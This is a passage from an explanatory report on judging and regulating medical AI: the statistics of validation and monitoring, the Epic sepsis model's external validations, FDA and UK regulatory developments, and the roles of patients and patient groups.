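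In a study where 20% of patients have the disease, a radiologist learns that about two in three of the system's flags are right. In a clinic where 2% of patients have it, five flags in six will be wrong, so her experience from the study would lead her to trust the system too much. A maker who quotes a positive predictive value should therefore say how common the disease was in the test, and a hospital should recalculate the value using the prevalence among its own patients.

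### What 300 cases without a serious error can prove

Makers sometimes report that a pilot produced no serious errors. If the true rate of serious errors is $p$, the chance of seeing none in 300 independent cases is $(1-p)^{300}$. At a rate of 1%, that is:

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

If a system makes a serious error in one case in 100, about one in 20 pilots of 300 cases would still find no serious errors. By the usual 95% standard, a pilot of that size with no serious errors rules out only error rates above about 1%. At that rate, a service handling 100,000 patients a year would make 1,000 serious errors a year.

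If no serious errors are found, dividing three by the number of cases gives a rough upper limit on the rate of serious errors. To rule out a rate above one in 1,000, a maker needs about 3,000 cases without a serious error. For Utah's groups of 250 prescriptions, a rate of 1.2% would still be possible even if reviewers found no serious errors. This estimate holds only if the pilot's patients resemble later ones and the reviewers noticed every error.

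### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems sells the health record software that more than half of US hospitals use. In 2018, it released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis several times an hour. Epic built it using data from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The model was a form of logistic regression, so clinicians could in principle have read it, but Epic kept it proprietary.

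Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. It told Fierce Healthcare that accuracy figures were on a website open to its customers (*Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*). Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before anyone had published an independent validation.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on patients at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUC of 0.63. These are the numbers behind the alerts:

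| Group | Hospital stays |
|---|---|
| All | 38,455 |
| With sepsis | 2,552 |
| With an alert | 6,971 |
| With sepsis and an alert | 843 |
| With sepsis, an alert and no timely antibiotics | 183 |

Wong and colleagues found that the model missed 67% of sepsis cases while sending alerts for 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff had to check about eight patients to find one case. The result in the last row is the most damaging, because an early warning is most useful when clinicians haven't acted yet. Staff would have had to check 38 flagged patients to find one with sepsis whose antibiotics were late.

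Much of the gap between the two AUCs came from the definition of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, who led the study, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic relied on billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, which they sometimes miss. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but its definition wasn't the one that matters to patients.

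Epic replied that the study did not account for the "required fine tuning" before real use (MedCity News, 2021). Hospitals can choose their own alert threshold, but Michigan's was within the range Epic recommended. Changing the threshold can't raise the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, then asked whether the model knew anything that doctors didn't. They studied 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis, and changed which scores they counted:

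| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Those signs included orders for antibiotics, fluids and blood tests. Alerts that came before any of the signs were right 5% of the time, about as often as picking patients at random. The record also holds less data so early in a stay, which may explain part of the drop, but the alert is still no more useful to a doctor. Researchers call it label leakage when a model's inputs contain traces of the answer. A held-out test can't reveal it, because the held-out records contain the same traces.

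Epic began work on a replacement sepsis model in February 2021, four months before Wong's paper appeared, and released it in 2022, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. It uses an international definition of sepsis, and each hospital can tune it on data from its own past patients. It combines many decision trees, so Epic replaced a readable type of model with an opaque one.

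The second version is clearly better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. The second version's AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. It stayed at 0.80 or above when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. This doesn't prove that opaque models are better, because the definition and the training data changed too.

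The alerts remain a burden. At a threshold that caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that began in the next 12 hours. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get far too many alerts or far too few.

Other weaknesses may make the results look better than they are. The new version was already sending alerts, which could have influenced the orders the researchers used to identify sepsis, although sepsis rates didn't change after its introduction. All four systems had also tuned the model, so a hospital that skips this step can't expect the same accuracy. The researchers recorded deaths but didn't design the study to test whether the model prevents them.

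A review of 22 studies found an average AUC of 0.65 for Epic's sepsis model, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Epic replied that those studies mostly covered its first-generation models. That is a fair point about the new version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the old one in August 2025, compared with 95 on the new one, so the results still matter for their patients.

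### What makers of cleared devices had tested

The public evidence for products on the FDA's list is often limited too, although Epic's model isn't typical of them. Most reach the market through the 510(k) pathway, in which a maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The pathway doesn't require prospective testing on people, as *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* notes.

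Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025:

| Evidence found | Devices |
|---|---|
| Authorised | 1,357 |
| Linked to a registered trial | 34 |
| Trial results in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 |
| Trial of outcomes such as death or serious illness | 3 |

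In radiology, only 3 of 1,059 devices had a registered trial. Of the 34 trials overall, 28 measured accuracy or another indirect measure of health, and companies sponsored 32. Nine reported results for any subgroup of patients, including three that did so by race or ethnicity. Among the cardiovascular trials, 42% excluded pregnant women, even though the devices would be used on them in practice.

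The title overstates what the method can show. The team found trials through links in the FDA's public summaries, so it could have missed trials that universities ran after a device went on sale. The true number is probably higher than 34, but it would have to be many times higher to change the general conclusion.

A separate count in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that 505 of 903 devices authorised by August 2024 had a clinical performance study. Such studies are a much broader category than registered trials and can include a maker's test on stored scans.

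Makers had recalled 2.6% of the devices with such a study and 7.8% of those without one. This is weak evidence that testing prevents recalls, because only 43 devices had been recalled, and products that combine software with hardware were recalled far more often (12.1%) than software alone (2.1%). After Ren and colleagues adjusted for such differences, devices with no information about a study had a recall rate 1.39 times as high, but the margin of error ran from 0.84 to 3.52, which includes the possibility of no difference.

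Recalls are also a poor measure of whether software gives good advice. If software that reads medical images misses slightly more cancers than it should, there may be nothing to prompt a recall, because each missed cancer looks like an ordinary human mistake.

### What the reporting standards ask for

Nobody can judge a study if its report leaves out who took part or what went wrong, so researchers have agreed on checklists of what to report for different kinds of study.

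TRIPOD+AI, which Collins and colleagues published in 2024, is a reporting guideline for studies that build or test a prediction model. Under it, researchers should report where the patients came from, how they defined the outcome, how they handled missing data, and how the model performed. A report on Epic's first version that included the outcome definition would have revealed the use of billing codes.

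DECIDE-AI (2022) covers the first small tests in live care. Reports should state who the users were, how far they followed the system's advice and what errors occurred. Gitau adds that researchers must document how the system communicates its uncertainty to users. CONSORT-AI (2020) extends the standard checklist for reports of randomised trials with items on the software version, the skills users need and how the software's output contributed to decisions. Gitau says CONSORT-AI and its companion for trial plans, SPIRIT-AI, also call for subgroup results and an open account of failures.

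A badly designed study can still follow these reporting standards, but they make its weaknesses visible. Wong and colleagues used TRIPOD+AI for their 2026 study and reported that the new Epic model gives no reliable score in a patient's first hour without a blood count. At Michigan, this excluded 30.1% of sepsis cases from the analysis. If those cases count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all sepsis there, compared with 60% in the main results. Doctors may well have spotted many of those patients on arrival, but a hospital needs to know that the software won't detect such cases.

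### US disclosure rules for tools in health records

Hospitals can't judge a tool from unpublished studies, so US regulators tried making developers disclose basic facts. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies health record software, and hospitals need certified software to avoid cuts to their Medicare payments. A rule from ONC (2024) required developers who supplied a predictive decision support tool with this software to provide "source attributes", often called a model card. These included the tool's intended use, its training data and how the developer had tested it.

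According to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*, the rule was meant to let users assess whether an algorithm was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. The rule had a wide reach because certified software supports care at more than 96% of US hospitals.

In December 2025, ONC proposed removing the model card requirements, citing a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. The American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep them, as TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports.

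The final rule, published on 28 October 2026, dropped many of the agency's other proposed cuts but kept this one. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that from 28 December 2026, developers no longer have to supply source attributes or meet the related risk management requirements. They may still have duties under customer contracts, FDA rules and nondiscrimination law, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification*.

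A hospital's analysts can use a model card even if, as ONC reasonably argues, few doctors would read one during a shift. A card repeats the developer's own claims, so one for the first Epic model would presumably have given an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. But analysts could have used it to ask how Epic defined sepsis and which inputs the model used. Usefulness to doctors at the bedside was therefore the wrong test. Hospitals that still want this information should require it in their contracts.

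### Whether trials are too slow

Developers object that software can change every month while a trial may take years, so the tested version may no longer be in use when the results appear. One trial design, by Wang and Baiocchi, assumes that the algorithm stays fixed throughout.

How long a trial takes depends largely on what it measures. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$, each group needs roughly this many patients:

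$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

A trial needs about 560 sepsis patients in each group to detect a rise in prompt antibiotics from 60% to 68%, as in Thailand, and about 13,500 in each group to detect a fall in deaths from 10% to 9%. The six Emory hospitals in the 2026 Epic study had 1,880 sepsis cases in two months. At that rate, they could finish the antibiotics trial in about five weeks, but the trial of deaths would take more than two years. Both would take longer if the hospitals randomised whole wards, which they might need to do to stop clinicians carrying habits over from one group of patients to the other.

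The objection is therefore right about deaths but much weaker for changes in care. Developers and hospitals can also match the test to the update. They can run another silent trial if only the model changes, but they need to test again with clinicians if the screen changes or the alerts go to someone else. The results of a trial that tests a way of working, such as how MASAI shared out mammograms, can still apply after an update if the new version performs at least as well. Relying on those results carries some risk, because clinicians may check less carefully as the software improves.

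The history of Epic's model also suggests that slow trials weren't the main problem. Hospitals used the first version for about three years before anyone published an independent test, although the data for one already existed. In the later Michigan study, the researchers only had to retrieve scores the hospital had saved, according to University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). Any hospital with the same records could have done this within months. If a maker can't keep one version unchanged for even five weeks, a hospital has good reason to limit the software to tasks where mistakes do little harm.

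### Questions to put to a maker

Regulators and patient groups can find gaps in the evidence for a model without understanding its calculations, but they need to ask about the company's financial interests, including those in other products. In *Raising the Bar for Medical AI*, Pesheva reports on a meeting where experts and patient advocates gave the example of a company whose AI detects strokes and which also sells devices to treat them. They wanted regulators to treat this as a conflict of interest.

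The answers below are invented, for a maker of a sepsis alert:

| Question | Adequate answer | Inadequate answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which patients did you test it on? | "Every adult admitted to four hospitals that supplied no training data. We excluded 9% and list the reasons." | "More than a million patient records." |
| What did you compare it with? | "The same wards' usual care, including the cases that staff spotted without help." | "An older algorithm." |
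| Which outcome did you measure? | "Deaths within 30 days, which we chose before the trial began, and time to antibiotics." | "It has an AUC of 0.90." |
| Which errors did it make? | "It missed 40 of every 100 cases, mostly patients who developed sepsis after surgery. Four alerts in five were false." | "There were no serious errors in our pilot of 300 patients." |
| Which groups did worse? | "It found 48% of cases in dialysis patients and 60% overall. We had too few pregnant women to tell." | "The model doesn't use race, so it treats everyone equally." |
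| Who reviewed the outputs, and for how long? | "Ward nurses on normal shifts, for six months. They spent a median of 70 seconds on each alert." | "A clinician is always in the loop." |
| Who paid for the study? | "We did. A university held the data, registered the plan in advance and was free to publish. We also sell a sepsis blood test." | "A peer-reviewed journal published it." |

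## Monitoring after approval and the part patients play

A maker's answers describe the software, patients and staff in its study, and any of these can change once a hospital starts using the product. The hospital may buy a new scanner, or the maker may install a new version under a change control plan. Clinicians may check less carefully after months without an obvious mistake. A change in performance from causes like these is called drift. Post-market surveillance, the collection and review of safety and performance data after a device goes on sale, should detect drift before it harms many patients.

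### How hospitals can follow performance

The most direct method is to audit a random sample of cases. An expert diagnoses each one from the original scan or record, and the hospital compares her diagnosis with the software's. She should make her diagnosis before she sees the software's, because experiments on automation bias suggest that seeing it first would make her more likely to agree. Audits take experts' time, so hospitals are tempted to keep them small.

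Override rates are easy to collect if the log already records them, but they are hard to interpret. If an AI is wrong in 5% of cases, and clinicians override half of its wrong answers and 2% of its right ones, they override 4.4% of all outputs. Suppose the AI's error rate then doubles to 10%, and the clinicians, who have come to trust it, override only a quarter of its wrong answers. The override rate barely changes, falling to 4.3%, but the final error rate rises from 4.4% to 9.3%.

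The UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which makers and regulators test how device rules work on real products. The programme's pilot showed that monitoring after sale should cover over-reliance by users as well as changes in performance.

Hospitals can also compare outputs with later diagnoses, which is the best way to find missed disease, but it is slow. Researchers in the Swedish mammography trial had to wait up to two years to count interval cancers. Patients also usually get another test only if the software flags them, so a hospital soon learns about false alarms but may never hear about a cancer that another hospital diagnoses. Linking its records to a national cancer registry would reveal many of these missed cancers.

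Drift alarms give the fastest signal because they don't have to wait for a diagnosis. A program compares recent inputs and outputs, such as patients' ages, missing blood tests and the share of cases flagged, with those from a period when the system worked well. If a chest X-ray tool starts flagging 12% of patients instead of 8%, someone should find out why. The tool may be as accurate as before, because a bad flu season can bring in more people with pneumonia. It can also get worse without setting off an alarm, for example if a new infection looks different on X-rays but affects patients of the same ages. A program that checks 50 measurements a week, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, will raise a false alarm about every two weeks.

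### Why 100 cases a month are too few

Suppose a tool's true error rate is 5% and a hospital audits 100 cases a month. It will find five errors in an average month, but the number will vary by chance. The standard deviation, which measures how far the count typically strays from the average, is:

$$\sqrt{100 \times 0.05 \times 0.95} \approx 2.2$$

Most months will therefore have between one and nine errors. If the true rate rises to 8%, the average month will have eight errors, which is still within that range. Even if nothing has changed, the audit will find eight or more errors in about one month in eight. The hospital has to decide how many errors should trigger an investigation:

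| Investigate at | False alarms if the rate is still 5% | Chance each month of detecting a rise to 8% |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or more errors | One every 8 months | 55% |
| 10 or more errors | One every 3 years | 28% |
| 12 or more errors | One every 20 years | 10% |

A hospital that investigates only at 12 errors would take about ten months, on average, to notice the rise. If the tool handles 2,000 cases a month, it would make nearly 600 extra errors in that time. The hospital would need about 1,050 cases from before the change and 1,050 from after it to have a good chance of telling the two error rates apart, according to the formula for trial sizes in the previous section.

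A better method is to add up the excess errors from month to month. The hospital takes a value halfway between five and eight, subtracts it from each month's count, and keeps a running total that can't fall below zero:

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + x_t - 6.5)$$

Here $x_t$ is the number of errors in month $t$, and $S_t$ is the running total. Four months with 8, 7, 9 and 8 errors give totals of 1.5, 2, 4.5 and 6. If the hospital investigates when the total reaches 5, it does so in the fourth month, although no single month had ten errors.

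Hospitals that use the same version can also pool their audits. Ten hospitals that each audit 100 cases a month would have 1,000 in total, though an average across all ten could hide a fault at one of them. Pooling matters even more for small groups of patients. If one patient in 20 is on dialysis, a monthly audit of 100 cases includes about five dialysis patients. If their error rate doubled from 10% to 20%, the audit would find one extra error every two months, which nobody would notice.

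### When a successful warning looks wrong

Some software predicts an event that doctors then try to prevent, so its correct predictions can look wrong. Suppose a model flags 100 patients and gives each a 40% risk of deteriorating. Without treatment, 40 of them would deteriorate. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent half of those cases, so only 20 patients deteriorate. Someone who compares the predictions with the outcomes will conclude that the model overestimates risk by a factor of two.

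But a bad model could produce the same figures. If the patients' true risk was only 20% and the treatment did nothing, 20 of them would also deteriorate. The hospital would want to keep the first system and switch off the second, but it can't tell from its records which one it has.

If the maker retrains the model on those records, it may learn that patients like these are at low risk, when they actually did well because doctors treated them. Asthma looked protective in the pneumonia data for the same reason. The updated model would then stop flagging patients who still need the treatment.

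The cleanest solution is to hide the alerts for randomly chosen patients and see how many deteriorate. Few hospitals would do this with a warning they believed in, although hiding alerts is easier to justify before a system's benefit is established. Hospitals can also measure something that treatment can't change, such as a blood test taken at the moment of the alert. Systems that read medical images have less of this problem, since a biopsy a week later will still show whether a tumour was there.

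Alerts can also make software look better than it is, because they prompt clinicians to place the orders that researchers use to decide who had the disease. A hospital has no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

### Gaps in incident reporting

A single patient's case can reveal a rare, serious fault that monitoring a rate might miss. In the UK, patients and health professionals can report suspected harm from medicines and medical devices to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme. Many clinicians don't know that the scheme already covers AI-enabled devices, according to *AI in healthcare*, the law firm Browne Jacobson's summary of evidence given to a national commission.

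Better publicity would help, but a report reaches the regulator only if someone notices the harm, suspects the software, and identifies the product and version. Patients may not know that AI played a part in their care, and a hospital that doesn't tell them loses their help in finding faults. Software that isn't legally a medical device, such as a general-purpose chatbot, may fall outside the reporting scheme.

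The number of reports is also a poor measure of how common a problem is. Ten reports about a product might come from 1,000 uses or from a million. Staff at a careful hospital may report more incidents than staff at a careless one, so a regulator that treated many reports as a sign of poor care would discourage reporting.

techUK, a trade body for technology companies, says there is wide support for a single national system for AI incidents. It could match similar reports from different hospitals. It would work much better if the software automatically filled in the version number, output and time, leaving the doctor or patient to describe what happened.

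### The UK's National Commission

The UK's National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare has made the most ambitious recent attempt to fix these gaps. The MHRA set it up in September 2025 as an independent advisory body. Its chair, Alastair Denniston, is an eye doctor in the National Health Service (NHS), and its deputy chair, Henrietta Hughes, is a GP and England's Patient Safety Commissioner.

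A public call for evidence ran from December 2025 to February 2026 and drew 761 responses. HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that 73% of respondents didn't think the current rules were enough to ensure safety and performance. Most wanted significant reform but not a complete overhaul, according to techUK. Browne Jacobson reports that 77% to 88% of each respondent group found the legal framework for liability insufficient or saw significant gaps in it.

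Two-thirds of industry respondents, however, said the framework restricts innovation, according to techUK's *Safe, Fast and Trusted*. Both criticisms can be true, because a regulator can take too long to authorise a product and then know too little about how it performs in use.

The Commission published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026, which the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) summarises. The government accepted all of them on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). Another law firm, in Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026), sets out what the response promises in practice:

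| Subject | What the Commission recommended | What the government has promised so far |
|---|---|---|
| Staged authorisation | New models start under close supervision and earn fuller permission | To explore such pathways |
| Monitoring | Continuous monitoring throughout a device's working life | Stronger surveillance and clearer requirements for evidence |
| Public safety information | Anyone can easily search a device's safety record, including adverse incidents | To make transparency one of ten priorities |
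| Human factors | Design that starts from the people who use the device | Guidance on usability and human factors, probably during 2027 |
| Shared responsibility | Contracts that divide duties clearly between makers and healthcare providers | A working group to clarify who is responsible for what |

The Commission compares staged authorisation to the L-plates that learner drivers display in the UK. The idea is sensible because a regulator can widen a model's use once it has performed well on real patients. However, a driving instructor can see the road and reach the brake, but a clinician supervising a new model may miss its errors for the reasons found in experiments. The regulator would therefore need to set pass marks in advance and require far more cases than the 250 prescriptions per drug group in Utah's pilot.

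Continuous monitoring is likely to add to the burden on healthcare providers and others who adopt AI, because they will have to collect performance data and respond to them, according to Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare*. Jennifer Dixon, who runs the Health Foundation, a charity that was the Commission's research partner, says the real test will be whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the scale now needed.

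The government has started with the AI Airlock, whose third phase will test ways to monitor and manage devices after hospitals begin using them, according to Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026). The programme has £1.2 million a year until 2029. At the prices people at large US hospital systems quoted to Cohen, that would pay for vetting about three to five complex algorithms a year. The Airlock isn't meant to vet every product, and it may well develop good monitoring methods, but hospitals will need much more money to use them.

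Dixon also points out, in *How to seize the growing opportunities of AI and technology ahead*, that some important questions may be outside the MHRA's scope, including whether clinicians find a tool usable, whether they invent unsafe workarounds, and whether it saves them time. A device can be as accurate as its maker promised while staff use it in a way nobody intended, so a regulator that monitors only the product will miss part of the risk.

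### What is accepted and what is law

The government's acceptance is a political commitment, and Burges Salmon notes that it brings no immediate legal changes. Makers and hospitals still have the duties they had before September. Those duties include some surveillance. Makers must report serious incidents with their devices to the MHRA, under rules that Great Britain tightened in June 2025.

The MHRA intends to publish draft guidance on change control plans by December 2026. By spring 2027, it plans to consult on which software counts as a medical device and how to classify it, and to publish a detailed implementation plan. Guidance can change how a regulator applies existing law, but tougher enforcement powers would probably need legislation.

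A health bill before Parliament would let ministers create a new licensing system for medical devices, including AI. Under this system, the MHRA could assess devices itself instead of relying on the outside bodies that now approve them, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026). The bill leaves the details to later regulations, so passing it wouldn't settle how staged authorisation would work. Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) confirms that the government intends to change the law as well as issue guidance.

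"Accepted" also means different things for different recommendations. A promise of draft guidance by December is easy to check, but a promise to explore staged authorisation could end with a decision not to introduce it. Patients' organisations can hold the government to the spring 2027 plan, which should set out who does what and by when.

Who shaped the recommendations also matters. The Commission was independent, but the regulator that created it would gain stronger powers from its advice. Dixon sat on the Commission while her charity ran much of its public research. techUK says six of the Commission's ten main findings from the call for evidence match positions techUK had put forward. None of this makes the recommendations wrong, and trade bodies and patients can want the same thing. But in the MHRA's press release, the company praising continuous monitoring sells AI monitoring, so its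 support is weak evidence that the policy will work.

### What patients and the public said

The Commission says it heard from more than 12,000 people. Only about 840 of them took part in the call for evidence or the in-depth workshops, so most must have contributed in other ways, such as the nationally representative polling by Ipsos. This matters because the methods produce different kinds of evidence. A poll can measure how common an opinion is, but people may answer in seconds about something they have never considered. A call for evidence attracts people with strong views or a professional interest.

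Workshops give people time to think. Between March and April 2026, the Health Foundation and Ipsos held a series of them with 78 members of the public in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. The principles that came out of them included these:

- Accuracy is the public's top priority.
- Human oversight is a critical condition for using AI.
- Regulation should be proportionate to the risk.
- AI shouldn't lead to worse care for any group.

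The workshops are more useful for learning the reasons people give after discussion than for measuring precisely how many of the public agree, because only 78 people took part. If 60% of a random sample of that size held some view, the true share could be anywhere from about 49% to 71%.

Citizens' juries go further by making people choose between options. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two UK juries, each with 18 members who met for five days. The jurors compared three AI systems that differed in accuracy and in how well they could explain their decisions, then voted for one in each of four scenarios, two of them in healthcare.

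The jurors preferred accuracy to explanation in healthcare, but in the other scenarios they valued explanation at least as much, partly because people could learn from it. A rejected job applicant can use a reason to do better next time, while a stroke patient mainly needs the right diagnosis quickly. The two juries had only 36 members in total, and the result depends on the levels of accuracy they could choose from, since people who would give up an explanation for ten more correct diagnoses in 100 might not do so for one.

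### Where the findings agree and conflict

The workshops and the juries agree that accuracy matters most. The public seems to value explanation less than many professionals do, which is a problem for the view that medical AI is safe only if someone can explain it. The AI Airlock pilot, for example, found that better explanations were crucial to clinicians' confidence. But confidence is a poor goal by itself, because clinicians in several experiments trusted wrong outputs that came with explanations.

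People told the Commission that they want to know when AI is part of their care and who is accountable if it goes wrong. A hospital can give them both pieces of information without explaining how a model reached its output, so someone could vote as the jurors did and still want to be told.

Accuracy and human oversight can conflict. In the lung pathology trial, pathologists working with the AI made over three times as many errors as the AI would have made alone. A citizens' jury could vote on whether to let the AI work alone on cases like those or accept the extra errors to keep human oversight, after hearing that the AI might do worse at another hospital. That would be more useful to a regulator than another poll asking whether people want a human involved.

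Improving overall accuracy can also conflict with the workshop principle that no group should get worse care. Suppose an update cuts errors from 6% to 4% for most patients but raises them from 6% to 9% for the one in 20 who are on dialysis. The overall error rate falls to about 4.3%, so the update looks better on average. A hospital following the principle would reject it, or at least keep the old version for dialysis patients, which it can do only if it measures the two groups separately.

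### Rights for patients

Regulation of this kind protects patients in general but gives individual patients little they can insist on. In *The Need for Patient Rights in AI-Driven Healthcare*, Ploug, Jørgensen and colleagues (2025) argue that regulating products by risk isn't enough, and that patients should also have the right to an explanation, to give or withhold consent, to a second opinion, and to refuse diagnosis or screening based on publicly available data. The last right would apply, for example, if a program searched people's social media posts for signs of depression.

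In their 2020 article *The Four Dimensions of Contestable AI Diagnostics*, Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm list what a patient would need to know to contest an AI diagnosis: the data the system uses, its possible biases, its performance, and how it divides the work with health professionals. Providing this information does not require an interpretable model, but it does require monitoring, because a patient challenging a result needs to know how the current version performs on people like her.

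The right to refuse AI is harder to put into practice. If a woman refuses AI at mammography screening, a hospital can ask two radiologists to read her images, as many already do. If she refuses software that sets the order of a waiting list, staff would have to find her place some other way, which might be slower or less fair to everyone else. Accommodating refusals also costs more as hospitals come to depend on the software and employ fewer people who can work without it.

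A second opinion is less useful if the doctor sees the AI's answer before she judges the case. The hospital would have to pay for her time, so lawmakers might reasonably grant the right to a second opinion only for decisions with serious consequences.

### What patient groups can do

Patient groups don't need new rights to ask for seats on the panels that choose and review a hospital's AI. Ideally, they would join before the hospital signs a contract, when it can still demand access to logs and performance data. Patient members who join after the launch should at least see the audits and be able to ask for the system to be paused.

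Patient groups can also ask for results for the people they represent. Suppose a kidney charity learns that a hospital's sepsis alert caught 29 of 60 cases in dialysis patients, or 48%, compared with 60% overall. With so few cases, the true figure for dialysis patients could be from about 36% to 61%, so the gap might be due to chance. If the charity collects the same figures from ten hospitals and finds 290 of 600, the range narrows to roughly 44% to 52%, and chance is no longer a good explanation. A national charity with members at many hospitals may be better placed to collect these figures than any single hospital.

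The FDA also has public databases that list AI-enabled devices, summaries of the evidence for many of them, recalls, and adverse event reports. Anyone can search them by product name, though a lack of reports doesn't prove that a device is safe. UK patients would have something similar if the government provided the searchable safety information that the Commission recommended. For now, patient groups can tell their members that the Yellow Card scheme covers AI devices and help them fill in a report, starting by asking the hospital which software it used.

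These tasks demand a lot from people who are often ill or caring for someone. Panels tend to meet during working hours, and unpaid places favour people who are retired or well off. Few members will know how to judge a margin of error. Hospitals can pay panel members and give them access to a statistician who doesn't work for the software's maker. Both would cost little compared with the software.

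Industry funding is a more delicate problem. Many patient groups take money from companies that make medicines and devices, and some couldn't operate without it. A group should disclose such funding, and its members shouldn't help decide whether a hospital buys a product from a company that funds the group. These rules are better than excluding every group with industry funding, which would remove some of the best-informed patients.

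Even an independent panel may not represent the patients most at risk. People who volunteer are more likely to be confident with technology and to speak the main language well, while AI may perform worst for people whose records contain little information because they rarely see a doctor. The MHRA (2026) reports that the Commission worked with National Voices, a coalition of health and care charities, to reach groups that consultations often miss. A hospital can do the same on a smaller scale by taking its audit results to a dialysis unit or a homeless shelter and asking the people there what has gone wrong.
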